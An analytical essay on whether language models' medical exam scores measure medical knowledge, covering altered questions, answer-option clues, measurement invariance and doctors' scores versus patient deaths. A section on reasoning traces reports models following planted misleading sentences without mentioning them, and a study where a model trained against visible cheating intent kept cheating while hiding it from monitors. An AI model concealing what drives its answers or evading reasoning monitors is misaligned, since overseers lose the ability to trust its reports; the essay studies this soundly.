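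All six models did worse on the altered version. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84%, OpenAI's o3-mini from 96% to 79%, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B from 81% to 43%. The other three lost between 26 and 37 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1's drop is the least certain because it is a net loss of six questions. The published confidence intervals don't help much, because their limits are all multiples of 1/74, which suggests that they were calculated from a slightly larger set of questions than the scores were.

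The altered version of a question can require more knowledge than the original, which weakens Bedi and colleagues' argument that a model that truly reasoned would do equally well on both because the clinical reasoning has not changed. Someone who knows only that the anterior ethmoidal artery comes from the internal carotid can answer the original nosebleed question. With that option gone, they have to know that all three remaining arteries are branches of the external carotid.

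Suppose a test-taker has a 90% chance of knowing the origin of each artery, independently, and picks an artery they are unsure about if they have ruled out the rest. They get the original right if they know about the anterior ethmoidal or can rule out the other three, which has a probability of

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.973.

They get the altered version right only if they can rule out all three arteries, which has a probability of 0.9³, or 0.729. Their accuracy falls by 24 points even though they used only anatomy both times. So a drop like those of the weaker models can happen without any shortcut.

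Another problem is that many medical questions ask for the best or most appropriate option. Removing the best treatment from the list may make the next best a defensible answer. This is presumably why many of the 100 questions failed the clinician's check, and a second clinician might have rejected a few more.

The obvious remedy is to give both versions to doctors, which Bedi and colleagues did not do. Evidence of a shortcut would then be the difference between the two losses:

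(model's original score − model's altered score) − (doctors' original score − doctors' altered score).

If doctors lost ten points on these questions, DeepSeek-R1's loss of nine would be unremarkable, but Llama's loss of 38 would still need explaining. Wen and colleagues expect that people would generally handle such changes well, but they didn't test people either.

Even the low scores are also evidence that the models do more than choose the most familiar-looking medical option. A model that always did that would never pick "None of the other answers" and would score zero on the altered questions. Blind guessing would give 25%. Llama, the weakest of the six, scored 43%, which is more than three standard errors above chance, so even it was often able to reject three wrong answers.

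The loss still matters for claims about professional knowledge, even if part of it reflects greater difficulty. Doctors don't get a list of diagnoses that is sure to include the right one, and they have to notice when none of the obvious ones fits. Wen and colleagues found all eight models substantially inconsistent on questions of this type. When they removed the right option and only told the models to say so if nothing on the list was correct, most models were right on fewer than 40% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. Bad luck on a second attempt is unlikely to explain much of this, since the larger models had mostly stayed correct after shuffling.

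### Polish exams and reasoning models

A larger study found similar losses and a flaw in the method. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) collected more than 38,000 questions from exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory specialists. They tested 21 models, though not the leading commercial ones such as Claude and GPT-5. In some questions, they replaced the right answer with "None of the answers is correct". In others, models had to identify every true statement or every correct answer. The best model, Qwen3.5-122B, averaged 77% on the original questions and 47% on the altered ones.

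Part of that loss comes from stricter scoring. If a question lists five statements and a model has a 90% chance of judging each one correctly, its chance of getting all five right is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The researchers also restricted most answers to the permitted letters or numbers, which apparently left the models little chance to work through a question in writing first.

One small medical model, MediPhi, scored nearly four points higher on the altered Polish exams than on the originals. Lasik and colleagues traced the gain to the model choosing "None of the answers is correct" too often. In a test where that option is always right, a model that chose it every time would score 100% without reading the questions. Bedi and colleagues' test has the same weakness, although the models they tested evidently tended to avoid the "none" option. A better design would include questions where "none" is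 available but wrong.

Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, usually lose less accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the only two in Bedi and colleagues' study, had the smallest losses. Wen and colleagues compared three reasoning models with the models they were built from and generally found the reasoning models more consistent, with some exceptions when helpful context was removed. The larger losses are therefore a poor guide to current systems. The six models that Bedi and colleagues tested were all available by early 2025, and the Polish study does not show how the best commercial models of 2026 would do.

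### An organ that doesn't exist

Griot and colleagues tested how well models score when they can't know the material. A doctor invented an organ called the Glianorex, with its own hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then each wrote a textbook of about 35,000 words on the organ and four-option questions based on that textbook. Together they produced 488 questions in English and translated them into French.

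The models had never seen the textbooks, yet they averaged 63.8%, when guessing would give 25%. Two doctors who tried 100 of the English questions both scored 27%. The doctors said the questions relied on invented terms and that they had mostly guessed.

To find where the models' advantage came from, Griot and colleagues gave another model, DeepSeek-V3, the options without the questions. Its accuracy fell from 70.1% to 46.5%, still far above chance. The options therefore contained some clue to the right answer, and the questions helped further. The model did not favour longer or shorter options to a statistically significant degree, so length was probably not the clue.

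A model that answers correctly without seeing the question may still be using medical knowledge. An anatomist who saw only the four arteries from the nosebleed question might notice that three share an origin and choose the fourth. Models couldn't have known anything about the Glianorex, because it is fictional, but general medical knowledge may have helped them. For instance, a disease name ending in "-itis" suggests inflammation, and a model that assumes an invented autoimmune disease behaves like a real one will sometimes be right.

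Subtracting the 64% from a MedQA score would be a mistake, because language models wrote the Glianorex questions and other language models may recognise the style in which they phrase a correct answer. Griot and colleagues used two different models as writers, shuffled the options and had doctors review a sample, but these steps wouldn't remove a stylistic clue that people can't see. Professional exam writers also try to eliminate clues to the correct answer. People use test-taking tricks too, such as avoiding options that contain "always" or "never", so the relevant difference between people and models is how much the tricks help them.

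Even if MedQA were as easy to guess as the Glianorex test, a very high score would still require a lot of knowledge. Suppose a model answers a share *k* of the questions from knowledge and gets 64% of the rest right by using clues. Its score is *k* + 0.64(1 − *k*), so a score of 94.7% means *k* is about 85%. With blind guessing on the rest, *k* would be about 93%. The adjustment is much larger at lower scores. For a score of 80%, *k* would be about 44% with clues and 73% with blind guessing.

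### A clue in the length of the answer

Questions that people write or select can contain clues as well. For *MRI-Eval*, Radau (2026) built a test of 1,365 questions about magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and the operation of GE's scanners, drawing on textbooks, manuals and course materials. Five models scored between 93.2% and 97.1%. Radau also found that in 84.9% of the multiple-choice questions, the right option was more than 1.3 times as long as the average wrong one. Someone who knew nothing about MRI would probably have done well by always picking the longest option.

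On the harder questions, all five models were 8.3 to 20.0 points more accurate when the correct option was conspicuously long. This is consistent with the models using length as a clue, but questions with long correct answers may be easier for other reasons, such as testing well-known principles that take a full sentence to state. Rewriting the wrong options to match the correct option's length and repeating the test would separate the two explanations.

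### Taking the options away

The simplest way to prevent a model from using any clues in the answer options is to remove the options and have it answer in its own words. Nananukul and Kejriwal did this with 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, a set of practice cases for the later stages of the USMLE. Another language model judged whether each answer matched the key. Across 12 models, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. GPT-5.6 Luna did best without options, but the published costs per correct answer imply that it got only about 66% right, compared with about 90% with them.

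Random guessing explains little of this drop. If the models had guessed at random whenever they didn't know, a score of 82.3% would mean that they knew about 76% of the answers, so removing the options should have lowered their score by about six points, not 31. Nananukul and Kejriwal interpret the drop as evidence that models rely heavily on the answer choices. The scores of the two models with special medical training fell the most, by 40.0 and 37.6 points, which suggests that some of that training improved their exam technique more than their recall.

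Less damaging explanations could account for part of the fall. People also find it easier to recognise an answer than to produce one, and this study didn't measure how far doctors' scores would fall. Some questions make no sense without their options. The nosebleed question begins "Which of the following", and someone who hasn't seen the list can't know how specific an answer the examiner wants. In the Polish study, medical experts reviewed 1,200 open-ended question-and-answer samples and marked 167 as having an invalid question.

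Radau's results help separate these explanations. Without answer options, GPT-5.4's overall score fell from 97.1% to 60.3%, but the drop varied greatly by topic. Its score fell only from 100% to 95.5% on the physics of tissue contrast, which any MRI textbook covers, but from 94.6% to 29.8% on operating GE's scanners. So removing the options does not by itself ruin a model's performance, and GPT-5.4 had scored high on multiple-choice questions about scanner operation despite weak recall. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named GRAPPA, a widely known imaging technique, when the question required GE's own, ARC.

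Radau also suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model agreed. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 60.3% to 67.4%, and the other three models also improved. Even a wrong option shows what sort of answer the question calls for. Some of the original loss of accuracy must therefore have come from uncertainty about the question, or from a failure to retrieve knowledge that a small hint could bring back.

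How much this matters depends on the work. A radiographer choosing a setting from a menu can see the options, so recognising the right one may be enough. A doctor with an undiagnosed patient has to think of the diagnosis without a list, so for that kind of work the score without options is a closer measure of the construct.

Memorised questions appear to be a smaller part of the problem. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed the models only the options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The best model reconstructed 26.8% of the questions, though it may have inferred some of them from distinctive options. Models were, on average, 7.4 points more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct. With those figures, leaving out every reconstructed question would lower a score by only about two points (0.268 × 7.4). Failing to reconstruct a question doesn't prove that a model never saw it, but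 the memorisation this test detects can't account for most of a 90% score.

### Written reasoning as think-aloud evidence

Reasoning models write out pages of intermediate steps, often called a reasoning trace, before they answer. This resembles the thinking aloud that Messick recommended. If the trace were a faithful record of how a model reached its diagnosis, a reader could check directly whether the model had used medical reasoning.

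DeepSeek-V3's written reasoning about the Glianorex included the remark that highly specific answers are "often correct when other choices are generic". At other times it treated made-up facts about the organ as established knowledge. However, asking for written reasoning barely changed the model's accuracy (70.3%, compared with 70.1% without), so it could evidently find the same clues without describing them. Written reasoning that contains no such remarks is therefore weak evidence that a model used no tricks.

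Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, measured how often models fail to mention a known influence on their answers. They added one misleading sentence to medical questions, which either gave false evidence for a wrong option or asserted without evidence that the option was correct. On the full set of 8,627 questions, the assertion was more effective. GPT-5.4 chose the suggested wrong option 49% of the time after an assertion and 21% after false evidence.

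They then examined 1,153 of the questions to see whether the models mentioned the planted sentence. In the two models with readable traces, 81% to 98% of the traces mentioned it. The answers that users see mentioned it much less often. GPT-5.4, whose full trace OpenAI does not release, did not mention the sentence in 87% of its visible responses, and in 61% of those it had chosen the planted answer. So in about half of all cases (0.87 × 0.61 = 53%), it gave the wrong answer that the sentence recommended without mentioning the sentence in its explanation.

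A full trace is much better evidence than the explanation attached to an answer. When Linzmayer and Elhadad had another model look for signs of outside influence, it detected 78% of the misled answers from the best traces and wrongly flagged 5% of normal ones. From visible responses alone, it never detected more than 32%. They developed its instructions on the same data, so it would probably do worse on new cases. For many of the models with the highest exam scores, though, outsiders can't read the full trace.

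Training can also make traces less informative. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, penalised a model during training when its written reasoning showed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer revealed the intention. Anyone judging it by its reasoning alone would have overestimated its improvement. The same could happen with exam questions if developers rewarded traces for looking like good medical reasoning.

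Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, therefore separate the reasoning a model expresses from the process that produced its answer. Their scoring guide, still untested, is meant to assess only the expressed reasoning. This division is sensible. People's accounts of their own thinking are also incomplete, and a clear and correct written argument is useful to a doctor who has to check it, whether or not it describes how the model reached its answer.

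### What intervention and interpretability can add

Researchers can also change the reasoning and observe what happens to the answer. Linzmayer and Elhadad selected 40 traces in which a small DeepSeek model had reached the planted answer without mentioning the misleading sentence planted in the question. They cut each trace off at various points, attached the first part to the same question without that sentence, and had the model finish it 30 times. If the model still reached the planted answer, the sentence's influence must have been present in the reasoning already written.

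With false evidence, about the first third of the typical trace was enough to lead to the planted answer at least half the time. With a bare assertion, it took about 72% of the trace. The written steps therefore had some influence on the answer, even though they did not state why they favored it. The experiment had no comparison with normal traces, so the later shift with a bare assertion may only reflect models' usual tendency to commit to an answer near the end. It also tested only one small model.

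Interpretability research studies a model's internal activity instead of the text it produces. In principle, it could show whether a model represents a diagnosis before it picks a letter, and whether suppressing that representation changes the answer. Such evidence would be hard to get from a human candidate. In *Critique of impure reason*, Sim and Chen (2025) noted a surprising lack of studies of how medical language models reason, as opposed to how accurate they are. The altered-question experiments only partly fill that gap, because they infer the process from changes in the answers.

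Researchers cannot yet fully explain how a large model gets from a question to an answer. They can identify some of the steps in particular cases, but a mechanism they find in one question about nosebleeds may not operate in other questions. Outsiders also usually lack access to the internals of the leading commercial models. Even a complete explanation would not settle what the construct, medical knowledge, includes. If a model rejected three wrong diagnoses by using statistical associations between symptoms and diseases, someone would have to decide whether that was a shortcut or a large part of what doctors mean by medical knowledge.

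## Spain's 2026 health-profession exams: whether questions measure the same thing in models and people

Even when a model answers medical questions from medical knowledge, its score may not mean what the same score means for a person. Comparing the two assumes measurement invariance, the condition that test-takers from different groups with the same level of the construct have the same chance of each response. For a question that is marked right or wrong, the condition is

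P(*X* = 1 | *θ*, *g*) = P(*X* = 1 | *θ*),

where *X* is 1 for a right answer, *θ* is the test-taker's level of the construct, and *g* is the group, here people or models. Once we know how much medicine a test-taker knows, learning that it is a model should not change our estimate of its chance on any question. Models may still know more than people on average. California's State Bar was checking for the same property when it looked for questions that were harder for some groups of candidates than for others of equal ability.

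Suppose that people and models with the same overall level of medical knowledge have these chances of answering two questions correctly:

| | Naming a rare enzyme | Picturing how a patient is lying | Expected total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Models | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The totals are equal but the patterns are opposite, so which group seems to know more depends on the mix of questions. On a 200-question exam with 150 questions of the first kind and 50 of the second, people would average 60% and models 80%. Reversing the proportions would swap these averages.

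A percentile like GPT-4's on the bar exam is therefore hard to interpret without invariance, even with the right comparison group. A pass mark has the same problem, because examiners set it by judging what a barely qualified person would get right.

### Twelve configurations on four exams

Spain uses four parallel multiple-choice exams to rank graduates in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy for specialist training. Each question has four options, and candidates lose marks for wrong answers. The medical exam counts for 90% of a candidate's final grade, according to *GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance*, a study of an earlier year's exam.

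In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (JMIR Medical Education, October 2026), García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three Claude 4.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) on the January 2026 exams. Each of these six setups answered once with a neutral prompt and once with an expert prompt, for a total of 12 configurations. The study's funder runs its own medical chatbot, which the researchers left out of the comparisons.

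The best configuration, GPT-5.2 at high effort with the neutral prompt, got 795 of the 839 valid questions right (94.8%). For 828 questions, the researchers had answers from all 12 configurations and data on how many candidates answered correctly. GPT-5.2 got 794 of those right, so it got only one of the other 11 right. Ten of those 11 were nursing questions without usable candidate data. Such a high failure rate suggests a fault in the questions or the data more than a gap in the model's knowledge.

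For each of the 828 questions, the researchers compared the share of candidates who got it right (among those who answered) with the share of configurations that did. The last column gives the rank correlation between the two shares, which would be 1 if the order of difficulty were exactly the same for people and models.

| Exam | Questions | Candidates' average | Models' average | Rank correlation |
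| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 203 | 67.7% | 95.9% | 0.30 |
| Nursing | 210 | 61.7% | 92.9% | 0.38 |
| Psychology | 209 | 55.2% | 89.8% | 0.49 |
| Pharmacy | 206 | 65.6% | 94.6% | 0.38 |
| **All four** | **828** | **62.5%** | **93.2%** | **0.40** |

To judge whether a correlation of 0.40 is low, García-Hidalgo and colleagues simulated what would happen if people and models shared a single scale of difficulty and the models were better by the same amount on every question. The simulation predicted a correlation of 0.63, with a 95% range of 0.59 to 0.66. It also predicted that all 12 configurations would correctly answer about 51 questions that fewer than half of the candidates got right, but the actual number was 147.

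### Wrong answers, longest options and images

On another 147 questions, the candidates' most popular answer was wrong. Candidates averaged 24.4% on these and the models averaged 79.5%, so the models usually did not repeat popular mistakes.

When the models answered incorrectly, they chose the wrong option most popular with candidates 63.7% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. If the models had spread their errors across the options as candidates did, the figure would have been 64.9%, a difference well within chance. The models' errors therefore seem to fall on the same wrong options as people's. García-Hidalgo and colleagues are more cautious and say the result establishes neither shared misconceptions nor a systematic difference. Both groups could choose a nearly right option for different reasons.

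A test-taker who always chose the longest option would have scored 34.6%, compared with 25% for random guessing. This is a much weaker clue than the one Radau found in questions about MRI. A simple program the researchers built to use length and other surface features did no better than the longest-option rule. The models averaged 93.2% on the questions this program got right and 91.7% on the rest, while candidates averaged 66% and 61%. After adjusting for how hard people found the questions, the researchers found no clear sign that the clues helped the models.

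Images made more difference. In the medical exam, the researchers supplied the images, and the models got 89.9% of the image questions right and 96.6% of the others. In the nursing and pharmacy exams, they withheld the images, and the models got 71.2% of the image questions right and 95.1% of the others. These comparisons can't isolate visual skill, because the exams differ in other ways and each figure for image questions comes from only 24 questions.

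Models could answer 71% of image questions without the images. In the earlier medical exam, some images were necessary and others only helpful, and the same may be true here. Where an image was necessary, a model that answered correctly without it must have used something other than what the question was meant to test.

### What a correlation of 0.40 can show

All 12 configurations answered 668 of the 828 questions correctly, or 80.7%. With so many questions tied as the easiest, the rank correlation could not have reached 1. If a share *q* of the questions tie and the rest have almost no ties, the highest possible value is

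√(1 − *q*³) = √(1 − 0.807³) ≈ 0.69.

The 0.40 is therefore out of a possible 0.69. The simulation accounted for this ceiling, so ties alone don't explain why the result fell short of 0.63.

The similarity of the models may explain some of the shortfall. Six of the 12 configurations are the same model, GPT-5.2, and the other six belong to one family. If GPT-5.2 lacks a fact at low effort, it probably lacks it at high effort too. In the extreme case where all 12 always gave identical answers, the highest possible correlation at the panel's average accuracy of 93.2% would be only about 0.44.

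The panel's 12 configurations are equivalent to somewhere between one test-taker and 12 independent ones. A simulation that treated them as independent would predict too high a correlation and, since similar models tend to be right together, too few questions that are hard for people and easy for every model. Those are the two ways the results differed from the simulation. When García-Hidalgo and colleagues tried other combinations of the configurations, the correlation ranged from 0.31 to 0.40, but every combination still used models from the same two developers.

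The order of difficulty can also differ between groups even when invariance holds perfectly. In item response theory, a question's discrimination is how sharply it separates strong from weak test-takers. A test-taker of ability 0 has a 12% chance of correctly answering a question with difficulty 1 and discrimination 2, and a 50% chance on one with difficulty 0 and discrimination 0.5. At ability 3, the chances are 98% and 82%. The first question is harder for an ordinary candidate and easier for an excellent one, although the same two curves apply to everybody. The researchers tried variants of their simulation with higher discrimination and with guessing, but each variant used a single discrimination value for all the questions.

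They acknowledge that their result counts against one simulation and does not rule out every account with a single scale of difficulty. They did not formally test measurement invariance, which would have required individual candidates' answers. They also ran each configuration only once and did not check for contamination. They conclude that a high score from a model should not be treated as the same evidence of competence as a high score from a person. They draw no conclusion about clinical performance and say the results do not invalidate the exams for human candidates.

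### Other evidence on what models find hard

Studies with more varied models have also found weak agreement between models and people on which questions are hard. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked over 20 models to rate the difficulty of 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam, each of which more than 300 medical students had tried. The ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.13 with the students' results, and the best model, GPT-5, reached 0.36. Difficulty estimates based on the models' own right and wrong answers to these and other exam questions matched human difficulty even less well than the ratings did.

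Counting right and wrong answers hides differences among questions that every model gets right. In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) partly avoided this problem by using the probability that each of 18 models assigned to the correct option. On the easiest set of English reading questions, the correlation between these probabilities and students' success ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. Agreement was generally weaker in history and economics. On some history questions for nine- and ten-year-olds, a few models assigned the correct option a higher probability when the question was harder for the children.

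Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, asked ten models to rate the difficulty of 1,031 questions from Brazil's national school-leaving exam. With the best prompt for each model, the rank correlations with actual difficulty ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and all the models rated the questions as easier than they were. Giving every question the average difficulty would have produced a smaller typical error than any model's. But predicting how students will do is a different task from answering the questions, and an expert can know a subject well and still misjudge what beginners find hard.

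Some results show much closer agreement between models and people on which questions are hard. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, cite a study in which the order of difficulty in GPT-3.5's answers correlated at 0.87 with the human order. In their own experiment, they gave models a 15-question test on subtracting fractions. When they told Gemini 3.0 Flash which skills each imaginary student had and lacked, the correlation between its question difficulties and real students' rose from 0.24 to about 0.9. The model could evidently work out what makes these questions hard for people, but that doesn't mean it struggles with the same questions.

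GPT-5.2 got one question on a physics test wrong in 97% of runs, although 87% of first-year students answered it correctly. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) attributes the failure to a quirk of translation. In Messick's terms, this is construct-irrelevant difficulty, and it made the model look worse at physics than it was. The Spanish exams had no question that at least 80% of candidates but fewer than half of the configurations answered correctly, but the simulation also predicted none because the models were so accurate.

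### Should AI have its own tests?

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop new tests for it. They point out that a heart-rate monitor attached to a robot arm may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. Test makers choose and calibrate questions using a particular human population, so a score from outside that population may not measure the same trait. Before interpreting an AI's score as they would a person's, researchers must show that the measurement model still fits.

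Their worked example is a personality test. One item, meant to measure open-mindedness, asks people whether they are inventive. In a human sample, open-mindedness explained about 36% of the variation in answers to this item. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the test 100 times, open-mindedness explained about 6%.

This is reasonable evidence against using the test on GPT-4 as if the model were a population, but repeated runs of one model are a poor match for hundreds of different people. If one person took the test 100 times, we would learn little from the variation in their answers about how people differ. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable. They also leave open what a representative sample of models would be, since many of the thousands available derive from a few originals. Anyone designing a test for AI would need to answer that question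 or use a method that doesn't depend on the answer.

The argument is weaker for professional knowledge than for personality. What a doctor needs to know depends on diseases, drugs and patients, and a question about a dose has the same right answer for a person and a model. People may find the question hard because they rarely use the drug or are tired by the end of the exam. It may be easy for a model that has read about the drug thousands of times, and the model may still know the answer in every sense that matters to a patient. A newly qualified doctor and a specialist near retirement would also miss different questions, though both know medicine.

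If the questions are a representative sample of those a doctor should be able to answer, and none of them leaked, a model that gets 95% of them right can answer about 95% of all such questions. This inference doesn't require invariance, so it holds even if the questions that are hard for the model differ from those that are hard for people.

Invariance matters more for knowledge the exam doesn't test. People usually learn basic things first, so examiners can assume that someone who answers hard questions about heart failure also knows many easier facts that aren't on the exam. This assumption is less safe with models. GPT-3 did better in college medicine than in elementary mathematics, and GPT-5.2 failed a physics question that most students found easy. A test for AI could usefully cover the basic knowledge that examiners take for granted in people, while keeping the profession's standard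 for a right answer.

### Borsboom, Messick and nomological networks

Sühr and colleagues adopt Borsboom's theory that a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in scores. A mercury thermometer meets both conditions, because temperature is real and changes in it move the mercury. On this theory, a test is not valid just because its scores are useful or correlate with other scores.

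The second condition is easier to investigate in models than in people. Researchers could train two copies of a model, leave cardiology texts out of one copy's training, and see whether that copy scored lower mainly on cardiology questions. If it did, that would be good evidence that learning cardiology affects the score, provided the omitted texts did not contain the exam questions.

The first condition is more contentious. Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that it is too demanding for research on language models. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in certain ways. Interpretability research has so far mostly found mechanisms for narrow abilities, such as addition.

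Messick's theory can be applied without answering that question, because it concerns whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation of a score. The Spanish correlation is evidence against the claim that a model's score means the same thing as a candidate's, but much weaker evidence against the claim that the model knows most of the material. Borsboom would mainly want to know whether the same attribute produced the answers in both groups. A correlation between question difficulties could suggest this but not establish it.

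Freiesleben objects that Messick's approach gives little help in defining a complex construct, and prefers Cronbach and Meehl's nomological network. For language models, researchers would build benchmarks for the tasks that the network links to the construct, then check whether scores across many models show the expected pattern. For example, reasoning scores should rise with working memory scores and be unrelated to emotional intelligence. Researchers can easily give the same models dozens of tests, which is hard to do with people.

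Freiesleben would start from an established theory of human abilities, so that words like "reasoning" keep their usual meaning, but accepts that the network for models may differ from the one for people. When the results don't fit, either the benchmark or the theory could be wrong, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first. Borsboom replies that correlations are never enough, however large. Freiesleben answers that if a real attribute causes the scores, the expected correlations should appear, so checking for them is at least necessary.

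The disagreement with Messick is smaller than it first appears. Messick also wanted convergent and discriminant evidence, and Freiesleben mentions the view that the three theories complement one another. The network approach adds a requirement that researchers state the expected relationships in advance. For medical knowledge, those relationships could not all be with other benchmarks, because Freiesleben requires a check against real outcomes whenever someone uses a score as a proxy for real-world ability, and in medicine the most important outcomes are those of patients.

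## Exam scores and patients: what they predict for doctors and for models

Several American studies have compared doctors' exam scores with their patients' outcomes. The evidence for language models is less direct. Researchers have checked benchmark scores against hospital records, watched members of the public ask models for advice, compared models with doctors on the same cases, and tested models in working clinics.

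### Doctors' scores and their patients' deaths

The USMLE, the American licensing exam that MedQA's questions come from, has three parts called Steps, which doctors take at different stages of training. In *The Relationship Between Licensing Examination Performance and the Outcomes of Care*, Norcini and colleagues (2014) compared Step 2 scores with deaths across about 61,000 Pennsylvania hospital stays under doctors who had gone to medical school abroad. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with roughly 4% lower mortality. According to *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance*, this was the only study of exam performance and patient outcomes at the time, and about a decade separated the exam from the deaths.

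Norcini later led a larger study of 196,881 hospital stays in the same state, in which each standard deviation increase in exam score was associated with 5.5% lower odds of death. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025) reanalysed those records in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, using a method that separates differences between doctors from differences between hospitals. Their sample included 150,907 patients treated by 1,744 doctors in 170 hospitals for one of five conditions, such as heart failure or stroke. About 2.7% of the patients died in hospital. After adjusting for the patients' age and illnesses and for several features of the doctors and hospitals, they found that each standard deviation increase in score was associated with 6% lower odds of death (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%).

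At that death rate, the difference is about one and a half deaths per 1,000 patients. That matters across a health system but is little use for judging any one doctor. On the log-odds scale, the variance between doctors was about 0.2. The score's coefficient was −0.06, so it explains 0.06² = 0.0036 of that 0.2, or about 2%. Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, it would explain only about 7%. Where doctors trained mattered more. Graduates of foreign medical schools had 17% lower odds of losing a patient than American graduates with the same scores, a gap equivalent to three standard deviations on the exam (0.94³ = 0.83).

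The reanalysis used the same data as Norcini's larger study, so it isn't independent confirmation, and it came from within the National Board of Medical Examiners, which co-sponsors the exam. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, used a national sample and a different exam, the one the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) uses to certify specialists. They followed 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, doctors who look after patients in hospital, through 455,120 hospital stays by older patients. Patients of doctors in the top quarter of scores were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. The seven-day death rate was 3.5%, so this is about three fewer deaths per 1,000 stays. They were also 9.3% less likely to return to hospital within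 seven days. By 30 days the relative difference in mortality had shrunk to 3.5%, and there was no significant difference in readmissions.

Because Gray and colleagues compared doctors within the same hospital, the results can't be due to high scorers getting jobs at better hospitals. They also examined the ratings supervisors gave these doctors at the end of residency, the years of supervised hospital work after medical school. Neither the overall ratings nor the ratings of medical knowledge were associated with any of the outcomes. The exam scores therefore reflected something that the supervisors missed, or at least did not record. But the confidence interval for the overall ratings was wide enough to include a 5% reduction in deaths, so the ratings may not be worthless.

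A further study, announced by ABIM (2025) in June, compared scores on the board's continuing assessment with outcomes for more than 260,000 hospital stays. Doctors in the top quarter again had 8% lower seven-day mortality, according to the Almanac, a magazine for medical educators. The stays took place in the two years before the assessment, so the study did not test whether scores predict later outcomes. The correlation between practising doctors' knowledge and their patients' outcomes is still evidence about what the score means.

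All of these samples leave out people who failed and never practised. Abulela and colleagues expect that this makes the relationship look weaker than it is. Without those people, the studies also can't show whether the pass mark is in the right place. In Kane's view, scores above the pass mark need not predict better work. The relationship is weak, as Kane would expect, but it still exists in the Pennsylvania samples, where every doctor had passed.

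Studies also link higher scores to less disciplinary action. Cuddy and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Relationships Between USMLE Performance and Disciplinary Action in Practice*, found that a Step 2 score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 25% lower odds of disciplinary action. *An examination of the associations among USMLE Step 3 scores and likelihood* found the same pattern for Step 3, the last part of the exam, among 275,392 doctors. But as with lawyers, discipline often concerns conduct more than knowledge. Patient deaths are a better criterion, and the studies of deaths give modest support to the claim that a high-scoring doctor has professional-level knowledge and uses it.

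### The live test that ended in 2021

Until 2020 the USMLE also included Step 2 Clinical Skills, a day-long, in-person test with actors playing the patients, which no chatbot could have taken. It was designed to assess communication and physical examination, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC). The exam's sponsors suspended it early in the pandemic and planned to bring back an improved version, but in January 2021 the USMLE announced that this work had ended. David Johnson explained in USMLE's *Discontinuing Step 2 Clinical Skills* (2021) that the pandemic, the cost of the test and doubts about its value had all contributed to the decision.

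Some evidence suggests that a live test measures something the written exams miss. *An examination of the relationship between clinical skills examination performance and performance* (2003) compared scores on an earlier clinical skills exam with scores on the written Step 2, for 6,372 foreign graduates and 858 American students. The correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.38, so the two exams shared between 3% and 14% of their variance. Measurement error must lower these correlations somewhat, since a few meetings with actors can't give a very consistent score. If the live exam had a reliability of 0.7 and the written one 0.9, correcting for this error would raise the highest correlation from 0.38 to 0.38 / √(0.7 × 0.9), or about 0.48, which is still far from 1. In Messick's terms, this weak correlation is discriminant evidence, and it suggests that dropping the live test made the exam narrower.

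Some of the material is still tested in other forms. Step 3 has computer-simulated cases, and Step 1 has more questions about communication than it used to. The sponsors called these formats "not a replacement" for the live test. Recognizing the best of four replies to an anxious patient is different from thinking of a good reply, and neither involves physically examining a patient.

For doctors, the loss is smaller than it looks, because medical schools and residency supervisors still observe them with patients for years. A model has no such record of supervised practice, so its developers would have to show separately that it can get the relevant facts from patients and that patients can understand what it tells them.

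### Why the correlation need not transfer

Even if doctors with higher USMLE scores lose fewer patients, it doesn't follow that a model with a very high score would lose fewer still. That conclusion assumes that knowledge alone produced the correlation in doctors. Doctors who know more may also be more diligent or have trained with better teachers, in which case the correlation includes the effects of diligence and training too.

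Suppose that the quality of a doctor's care depends on knowledge, *K*, and on other clinical skills, *S*, both measured in standard deviations from the average doctor:

quality = 0.1*K* + 0.2*S*.

If *K* and *S* correlate at 0.5 among doctors, a doctor who is one standard deviation higher in knowledge will on average be half a standard deviation higher in the other skills. In a study of exam scores, quality would then rise by 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2 for each standard deviation of knowledge, and half of that rise would come from skills the exam didn't test.

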